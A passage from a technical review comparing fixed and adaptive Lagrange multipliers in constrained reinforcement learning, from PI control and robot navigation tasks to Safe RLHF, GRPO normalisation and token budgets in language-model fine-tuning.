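This probably explains why PI control failed on the goal task in 2025. Fifteen of the 25 fixed weights tested there were 4 or higher, which suggests that λ* was in that region. At a steady excess of 25, PI control would take 1,600 epochs, or 32 million steps, to raise λ to 4, while Adam would take about 115 epochs.

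The experiments also barely tested proportional control, because the gains were so low. At an excess of 25, the proportional term adds at most 0.0025 to λ. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains 250 to 1,000 times as high, even after adjusting for their rescaled costs. The steadier λ in the 2025 experiments therefore came mostly from slow integral control, which cannot change λ quickly, and provides little evidence about the damping that PI control is meant to provide.

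The PID code in OmniSafe (2023) weakens the proportional term further at first. It smooths the excess as Stooke and colleagues did, so the first measurement counts for only a twentieth of its size. (The comments in that code describe adding the controller's output to the old λ, but the code replaces λ with the output, as in the original algorithm.)

The new starting value of 1.0 creates a different problem for a slow controller, because the code uses it as the initial value of the integral. If the cost is zero and the limit is 25, the integral falls by 0.0025 per epoch and takes 400 epochs to reach zero, and the agent is penalised unnecessarily for most of that time. With the same gains and a limit of 400, the integral falls sixteen times as fast, by 0.04 per epoch, and reaches zero after 25 epochs. With Adam, λ falls from 1 to zero in about 29 epochs at either limit. A comparison across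 limits that keeps the PI gains constant therefore partly measures how well those gains suit each limit.

Adam can keep raising λ after the cost falls below the limit, because it averages recent gradients. The OmniSafe code passes only the learning rate, so Adam uses its default weight of 90% on past values. Suppose the cost is 50 over the limit for 20 epochs and then drops to 10 below it. The plain rule would start lowering λ at once, but Adam would keep raising it for another 15 epochs, from 0.70 to about 0.90. Sohrabi and colleagues found the same effect for momentum. Some of the oscillation that experiments attribute to gradient ascent may therefore come from Adam.

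The fixed weight came from a large search, while neither adaptive method was tuned for these tasks. Gradient ascent still did at least as well as the fixed weight, which is good evidence that its default settings work on a range of tasks. Its near tie with PI control is much weaker evidence about how the two adaptive methods compare, because it depends on one pair of gains that made the controller unusually slow. It does not overturn the results of Stooke and colleagues, who varied the gains widely.

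### A visual signal in the multiplier update

Tetteh and Fleming tried to make the multiplier respond to danger before a collision happens. In their driving tasks, cost appears only when the car hits something or leaves the road. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, to compare pictures of the scene with phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". A high average danger score raises λ:

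change in λ follows (J_C − d) + 0.01 × (danger score − 0.5).

The danger score lies between 0 and 1, so the extra term cannot exceed 0.005. The median difference between cost and limit was 15.2. Over 8,572 epochs from 189 training runs, the extra term never reversed the sign of a non-zero excess. Tetteh and Fleming replayed the recorded updates without the extra term, and λ changed by at most 0.00036 in any run.

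Once λ stops changing, the term has the same effect as slightly lowering the cost limit. The average danger score on a racing task was 0.624, which lowered the limit from 25 to 24.9988. To lower it by one unit, the weight would have to be about 8 instead of 0.01. Even with that weight, the update would use only an average over all episodes in an epoch, which removes any information about when the danger arose. The result shows that this change was too small to matter, but it is not evidence that other changes to the multiplier rule would be harmless or useless.

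The images did not provide an early warning on the racing task either. Tetteh and Fleming checked whether the scores could distinguish the 1 to 40 steps before a collision from other moments without contact. The danger score should have been higher before a collision, but on average it was lower than at those other moments.

The method also rewarded the car for scenes that matched safe descriptions. On the hardest setting of a driving simulator, 19.4% of episodes had more than four times the permitted cost, compared with 31.6% under PPO-Lagrangian. On the easiest setting, the share was higher than under PPO-Lagrangian, at 32.7% compared with 14.0%. The multiplier was practically the same in both methods, so these differences must come from the reward or from chance. Some of the improvement on the hardest setting may come from cars that hardly drove, since 28.6% of episodes had no cost and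 almost no return, compared with 5.2% under PPO-Lagrangian.

Two other results from this study bear directly on cost limits and multipliers. The first comes from training on the racing task with the extra term removed from the λ update, at three limits:

| Limit | Mean cost over the last 10 epochs |
|---|---|
| 15 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 43.8 |
| 35 | 46.5 |

More than doubling the limit raised the cost by only 4. Adam is probably the reason. While the cost is above all three limits, λ rises by about 0.035 per epoch at each of them, so the limit hardly affects training. At that rate, λ can reach only about 1.75 in the 50 epochs these runs lasted. The evidence is thin, because the runs at 15 and 35 used one seed each, with images scored less often. But it suggests that short runs are a poor test of gradient ascent, because λ may not have time to reach λ*.

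The second result is that the apparent effect of PID control depends on how the baseline is configured. Tetteh and Fleming trained ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on the racing task in two configurations. One made 10 passes over each batch of experience, started λ at zero and had a mean test cost of 108.6. The other made 40 passes, started λ at 0.001 and had a mean test cost of 10.7. Constraint-controlled PPO, with 40 passes and PID gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, had a mean test cost of 23.2, which is 79% lower than the first baseline's but more than double the second's.

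More passes may let the policy follow λ more closely, but the two baselines also used different seeds, and the better baseline had only two seeds. A low cost also meant little on this task, because cost rose with distance travelled across methods, and none of the policies with measured progress completed even one stage of the route. The comparison still shows that ordinary training settings can matter more than the choice of multiplier rule.

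### Adapting λ after training

All the multipliers so far change during training, when the policy network has to adjust to each new value of λ. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, adapted λ after training had finished. Their agent is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It is trained on recorded attempts at many tasks, then improves on a new task by using its own history as input, without changing its parameters.

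A separate part of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ(a) of each action a. The method, A-Lag, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ(a)) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With λ = 0.4, the probability of an action with a predicted cost of 2 falls by more than half relative to that of an action with a predicted cost of 0. If all actions have the same predicted cost, λ has no effect.

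λ starts at zero for each new task. After every episode it changes by

η × (episode cost − budget)/(largest budget),

and stays between zero and a maximum, λ_max. In a grid world called DarkRoom, η and λ_max are both 1 and the largest budget is 15. If the budget is 4 and an episode costs 10, λ rises by 0.4. If the next episode costs 1, λ falls by 0.2.

Kwon and colleagues compared this rule with a constant λ on the same trained network, so differences in training cannot affect the result. To choose the constant, they tried a range of values on the training tasks and, among those that did not clearly reduce the return, took the one with the fewest violations. In the navigation tasks, the return is the success rate, and a violation is an episode whose cost exceeds its budget.

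| Environment | Fixed λ | Return: fixed / adaptive | Mean cost: fixed / adaptive | Violations: fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 0.831 / 0.832 | 3.47 / 3.45 | 19.0% / 18.0% |
| Point, goal | 1 | 0.150 / 0.164 | 10.17 / 9.69 | 13.7% / 13.7% |
| Car, goal | 0.3 | 0.484 / 0.461 | 13.29 / 11.80 | 18.7% / 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 220.8 / 218.5 | 3.94 / 3.59 | 18.0% / 15.8% |
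| Ant | 10 | 274.4 / 286.4 | 3.49 / 4.08 | 17.4% / 18.4% |

The adaptive λ gave a lower mean cost than the fixed λ in four of the five environments, but it was often simply larger. On the training tasks, its average peaked at between 25% and 46% of λ_max. For HalfCheetah, where λ_max was 10, the peak was therefore at least 2.5, compared with a fixed value of 0.3. The adaptive λ was also higher in the two goal tasks. In Ant it was lower than the fixed value, and the fixed value gave the lower cost and return.

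The fixed and adaptive multipliers were of similar size only in DarkRoom, where their results were almost identical. The adaptive rule reduced violations by one percentage point and lowered the average excess over the budget from 0.46 to 0.39. This comparison is the closest the study comes to isolating the benefit of feedback, and the benefit is small. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a fixed λ matched to the average size of the adaptive one.

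A larger penalty does not always reduce the cost in this method, because the network predicts only the cost of the next step, and an action with a low immediate cost can lead to higher costs later. In Ant, the adaptive multiplier reduced violations from 21.0% to 18.4% compared with no penalty, but raised the mean cost from 3.54 to 4.08. Its violations were less frequent but larger. In the two goal tasks, some higher fixed values of λ also led to more violations than lower ones.

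The adaptive rule also required a search. Kwon and colleagues set λ_max separately for each environment by testing eight fixed values from 0.3 to 1,000 and choosing the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its return. The fixed λ came from the same search. In the car's goal task, no tested value met this criterion, so they used the smallest, 0.3, though an even smaller value might have worked better. They chose η by trying three values in DarkRoom.

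In principle, this setting should favour an adaptive λ. Each deployment had its own budget, from 1 to 15 in DarkRoom and from 10 to 50 in the goal tasks, and a single fixed λ was used for all of them. An adaptive λ can stay at zero when the budget is large and rise when it is small. But it starts at zero and has little time to rise, since a deployment lasts only 10 episodes for HalfCheetah and Ant. The published averages combine all budgets. Separate results for small and large budgets would show whether the adaptive rule helps with the small ones, where a fixed λ chosen for the average budget is most likely to be too low.

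## Adaptive multipliers in language-model fine-tuning

A language model is a policy too. The prompt and the text so far make up the state, the next token (a word or part of one) is the action, and an episode is one complete response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and its scores serve as the reward. The constrained version adds a cost model that scores harm. If r(y) and c(y) are the two scores of a response y, the problem is to

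maximise E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(y)] ≤ d.

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved from it. Training needs the KL penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and pushing its score too high often makes the responses worse. The multiplier λ weighs c(y) against r(y), as it weighs collisions against progress for a robot.

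### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of an adaptive multiplier in language-model fine-tuning. Annotators ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so unsafe responses should score above zero and safe ones below.

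Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score at most zero, but they found this hard to guarantee, so they limited the average score instead. They set the limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the second and third.

The multiplier follows the gradient rule on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where J_C is a moving average of the cost scores. This keeps λ positive, but it also makes the speed of adjustment depend on λ, because each update changes λ by roughly αλ²(J_C − d). With α = 0.04 and a steady excess of 1, λ would take about 225 updates to rise from 0.1 to 1, and then fewer than 30 to pass 100 if nothing capped it. A multiplier that has fallen during a safe stretch is slow to respond when harm returns. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same rule for models that also take images.

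Dai and colleagues divide the policy objective by 1 + λ, as in constraint-controlled PPO. They split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost, so its weight is β/2 after the division at any λ, which corresponds to (1 + λ)β/2 before the division. A higher λ therefore also pulls the model more strongly towards π_ref, so the method solves a slightly different problem from the one stated above.

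"Safe RLHF" (Dai et al., 2023) reports three rounds of fine-tuning that started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The share of harmful responses on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful. But each round also used new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the multiplier.

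Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights in a separate experiment. They trained on r − νc with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the responses with those of the starting model. Weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness for harmlessness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

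This grid is much finer than RCPO's around the useful values, so the comparison is better evidence for adapting λ. Dai and colleagues plot the win rates without giving figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The formula for the fixed weights also doesn't divide by 1 + ν, so at ν = 100 the scores are about a hundred times larger relative to the KL penalty than they would be in Safe RLHF. This scaling may explain some of the difference in win rates. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

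### Computing λ before training

In theory, the KL penalty makes a fixed weight sufficient. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to calculate λ* before training the model.

For a single prompt, let S(y) = r(y) − λ(c(y) − d), and define a new policy by reweighting the starting model:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(S(y)/β)/Z, with Z = E_ref[exp(S(y)/β)].

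Solving this for S(y) and averaging over any policy π gives

E_π[S(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π_λ).

The last KL term is never negative, and it is zero only if π = π_λ. So π_λ is the best policy for this λ, and the maximum of the Lagrangian is β ln Z. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β E_prompts[ln E_ref[exp((r(y) − λ(c(y) − d))/β)]].

The first derivative of D is the limit minus the average cost under π_λ. Its second derivative is the variance of the cost among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. The variance cannot be negative, so D is convex. If responses to the same prompt differ in cost, D has a single minimum, and the cost of π_λ falls smoothly as λ rises. The ties in the example with policies A and B then cannot occur, and training at λ* leads to the constrained optimum.

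How accurate λ has to be depends on β. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give an example with two possible responses. One has a reward of 1 and, in the notation used here, a cost of 1. The other has neither. The starting model chooses the first 30% of the time, and the limit on average cost is 0.3, so λ* = 1. The formula for π_λ gives these shares of costly responses:

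| Weight λ | β = 0.05 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% | 34% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 5% | 26% |

A 10% error in the weight hardly matters when the KL penalty is strong, but when the penalty is weak, a small change in the weight makes the cost almost jump, as it did on the nearly straight frontiers of the navigation tasks.

D(λ) depends only on responses from the starting model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and minimised D numerically to find λ*. They then fine-tuned the model once, with the reward r − λ*c. The same scored responses can be reused for other limits and values of β, whereas an adaptive multiplier needs a new training run for each.

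They tested eight safety targets, each with a single constraint. The calculation predicted the improvement in the trained models' safety scores well, and the models nearly met their targets. The estimate of λ* was stable with about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict targets. A small sample contains few very safe responses, so the calculation needs a larger λ to reach the target.

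In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Huang and colleagues' models had a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety than the first-round Safe RLHF model. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of fixing λ, because Huang and colleagues trained on preference pairs constructed from the scores, while Safe RLHF used PPO.

### Errors in the cost model

Huang and colleagues prove that errors in the reward model lower the achieved objective, and errors in the cost model loosen the constraint, by at most an amount proportional to the size of the error. They measure this as the error in a model's score difference between two responses to the same prompt. An error that shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally has no effect, because their constraint requires an improvement over the starting model rather than an absolute score. Under an absolute limit, a cost model that scores everything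 2 points too low would let the true average exceed the limit by 2 points.

The constant in that bound can be large, because training favours responses whose cost is scored too low. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.1, and the cost model scores one kind of harmful response 0.2 too low. The formula for π_λ then makes that response e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the others as it should be. An adaptive multiplier that uses the same cost model is updated from cost estimates that contain the same error.

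Adapting λ does help with a different error, which arises when training does not produce π_λ. The closed form assumes that the network can represent π_λ and that training finds it. If either assumption fails, an adaptive λ responds to the cost of the trained model, whereas a precomputed λ stays fixed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without training the model.

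### An optimistic update for λ

Li and colleagues keep the adaptive multiplier but update it with the optimistic rule, which accounts for the trend in the excess cost. They prove that if the policy can be any distribution over responses, the distance from the latest policy and multiplier to the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step. For a neural-network policy, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

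In their example with two responses, β is 0.05 and the step sizes for the policy and λ are both 0.6. The plain rule kept oscillating, while the optimistic rule converged. As in the linear model of PI control, updating the policy and λ from their old values makes the swings grow, here by about 2% a step. The KL penalty adds some damping, but too little to prevent this growth.

Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-7B with PPO, again with the Safe RLHF models for reward and cost. The optimistic version met the safety constraint, while the plain version ended up less safe and less helpful. The researchers deliberately chose large step sizes to make the plain rule unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times that of Safe RLHF, and the multiplier's was at least twelve times as high. The experiment shows that the optimistic rule can handle large step sizes, but it doesn't show whether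 the rule helps at ordinary ones.

### How GRPO can cancel the multiplier

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), now common for training reasoning models, does not use a critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If −λc is added to the reward before this step, the division can cancel λ.

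*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) describes the extreme case. Suppose two responses to a harmful request have harm probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6, and the reward is 1 minus that probability. With λ = 0 the scores are 0.8 and 0.4, and with λ = 4 they are 0 and −2. After normalisation, both pairs become +1 and −1, so the larger multiplier has no effect. In Han's runs with this form of GRPO, the multiplier on harm rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the harm rate on held-out prompts was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without the constraint.

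When the reward and the cost measure different things, λ does not cancel completely. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that normalising the sum gives

A = (λ_R σ_R/σ_S)Z_R − (λ_C σ_C/σ_S)Z_C,

where Z_R and Z_C are the separately normalised reward and cost, σ_R and σ_C are their standard deviations in the group, σ_S is that of the sum, and λ_R and λ_C are the intended weights. They call the terms in brackets the effective weights.

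Within one group, the sum still trades reward against cost at the intended rate, because σ_S divides both. The distortion arises between groups. If every response in a group has the same cost, only the reward varies, and normalisation scales it to full size even if its weight is 0.05. If every response has the same reward, normalisation scales the cost to full size instead, however small its weight. This probably explains a result from Girgis and colleagues' grid world, where a fixed weight of only 0.01 on stepping in lava made the agent avoid it almost entirely.

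Their solution is to normalise the reward and the cost separately and then combine them as λ_R Z_R − λ_C Z_C. This gives λ a consistent influence but, as they acknowledge, does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. In a group of eight responses, a single violating response gets a penalty of about 2.6λ_C, while four violating responses each get a penalty of λ_C. Without division by the standard deviation, these penalties would be 0.88λ_C and 0.5λ_C. An adaptive multiplier can compensate for much of this rescaling, since it keeps changing until the measured violation rate meets the limit.

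### Fixed and adaptive weights for driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, to plan driving routes. The reward covered progress and comfort, and the constraints required the model to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each at a rate of 99%. They compared learned multipliers with two sets of fixed weights, one with equal weights and one that put 0.8 on staying on the drivable area, the starting model's main weakness. The overall score runs from 0 to 1.

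| Method | No collision | On drivable area | Score, real scenes | Score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal weights, sum normalised | 89.1% | 62.5% | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Informed weights, sum normalised | 88.7% | 64.3% | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Informed weights, separately normalised | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adaptive, sum normalised | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.743 | 0.436 |
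| Adaptive, separately normalised | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.737 | 0.536 |

The first two columns are for real scenes. Adaptive weights did much better than fixed ones under either form of normalisation, although no method reached 99% on the drivable area. PPO-Lagrangian, which has critics and does not depend on normalising within groups, did best on the synthetic scenes.

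Even with a weight of 0.8 on staying on the drivable area, the model left it more often after training than before. In groups where all the routes stay on the drivable area, or all leave it, normalising the weighted sum of the objectives gives progress and comfort their full influence despite their small weights. Normalising each objective separately helped, but the score remained below the starting model's. Trying only two sets of weights for four objectives does not rule out a good fixed set. Training again with the adaptive run's final weights held constant would have been a useful check.

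They also trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on school arithmetic problems. The reward favoured short answers, while correctness and two formatting rules were constraints. The baseline was GDPO, which normalises each reward separately but has no learned multipliers.

| Model size | GDPO: correct / tokens | Adaptive: correct / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 62.9% / 297 | 71.2% / 293 |
| 3B | 77.0% / 330 | 80.2% / 350 |
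| 7B | 76.8% / 127 | 88.7% / 257 |

The advantage is clearest for the smallest model, because both methods produced answers of equal length. The 7B model was more accurate but used twice as many tokens, so the two methods may have reached different points on the same trade-off between accuracy and length.

### Token budgets

Reasoning models often write far more than they need. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a budget of B tokens for the average response. It updates the multiplier λ using (average length)/B − 1, but the penalty on a response of length L is λ max(0, L/B − 1), so responses of up to B tokens are not penalised.

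They introduced this cut-off because an ordinary linear penalty drove the model towards extremely short answers. GRPO's normalisation probably made the problem worse. When every answer in a group is correct, even a tiny λ produces a full-strength push towards the shortest one. The cut-off removes this push once all the answers fit the budget. *LEAD* (2026) also criticises combining accuracy and length before normalising.

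Liu and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepScaleR with a budget of 2,000 tokens and DeepSeek with a budget of 1,500. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of mathematics problems. The fixed penalty is an earlier method called Efficient-Reasoning.

| Method | DeepScaleR: accuracy / tokens | DeepSeek: accuracy / tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% / 5,176 | 46.7% / 9,940 |
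| GRPO, no length penalty | 48.4% / 3,484 | 44.5% / 4,892 |
| Fixed penalty | 47.2% / 3,277 | 43.6% / 4,382 |
| Adaptive penalty | 50.3% / 2,462 | 44.6% / 2,914 |

The adaptive penalty gave shorter and more accurate answers than the fixed one on both models. But the fixed penalty also used a different formula, and the table includes only one setting of it. GRPO alone halved the length of DeepSeek's answers, probably because training capped responses at about 4,000 tokens. The multiplier therefore accounts for only part of the reduction. Both models trained with the adaptive penalty exceeded their budgets on the test problems, where they could write up to 32,000 tokens.

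Liu and colleagues prove that the cut-off lowers accuracy by at most B/L_max, where B is the budget and L_max is the longest response allowed. The guarantee is weak here because a B of 2,000 and an L_max of about 4,000 allow a loss of about 50 percentage points. *LEASH* (2025) also adapts a length penalty and reports cutting reasoning length by 60% on average with competitive performance.

### A multiplier that reads a biased score

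A scorer used only to rank responses just has to order them correctly, but an adaptive multiplier also compares the scorer's average with the limit, so that average has to be accurate too. Han shows that if the scorer overstates a rate by b, a multiplier λ that settles between zero and its cap holds the true rate at the limit minus b. If that rate is unattainable, λ rises to its cap. If the scorer understates the rate by enough, λ stays at zero and the constraint has no effect.

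Han trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, to help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones. The scorer, a frozen 4B model, estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%, so the multiplier on refusals kept rising and counteracted the one on harm. Han corrected this with a calibration map, which converts raw scores into realistic probabilities without changing their order. The map applies to the penalty and the multiplier update, but not to the basic reward.

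These runs left out the division by the standard deviation and used one seed each. The harm rates come from about 1,025 held-out prompts and the refusal rates from 100.

| Method | Final λ: harm / refusal | Harmful | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | – | 13.3% | 2% |
| Fixed weight on harm | 2 / 0 | 9.7% | 4% |
| Adaptive, raw scores | 3.09 / 2.80 | 12.7% | 2% |
| Adaptive, raw scores, refusal limit of 26% | 2.44 / 0 | 9.5% | 3% |
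| Adaptive, calibrated scores | 2.09 / 0 | 7.1% | 4% |

The fixed weight did better than the adaptive multipliers that used raw scores, because it could not change in response to the false refusal rate. Raising the refusal limit to 26% cancelled the bias, and the adaptive run then did about as well as the fixed one. The calibrated run did better still, although its final multipliers were almost the same as the fixed weights. If the fixed run used raw scores in its penalty, the improvement probably came from calibrating the penalty rather than adapting λ. A run with a fixed weight of 2 on the calibrated penalty would have shown whether it did.

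The evidence that calibration itself helps is stronger. Over three seeds, it lowered the harm rate from 11.9% to 6.1% without the division, and from 7.6% to 4.8% with separate normalisation. Standard GRPO without a constraint had a harm rate of 8.9%.

Even with calibrated scores, the harm rate on held-out prompts differed from the limit. Limits of 20%, 10% and 5% gave rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. The multiplier is updated using only the training prompts, and the held-out prompts included other kinds of attack, so a designer who needs a particular rate in use would have to measure it separately and adjust the limit.
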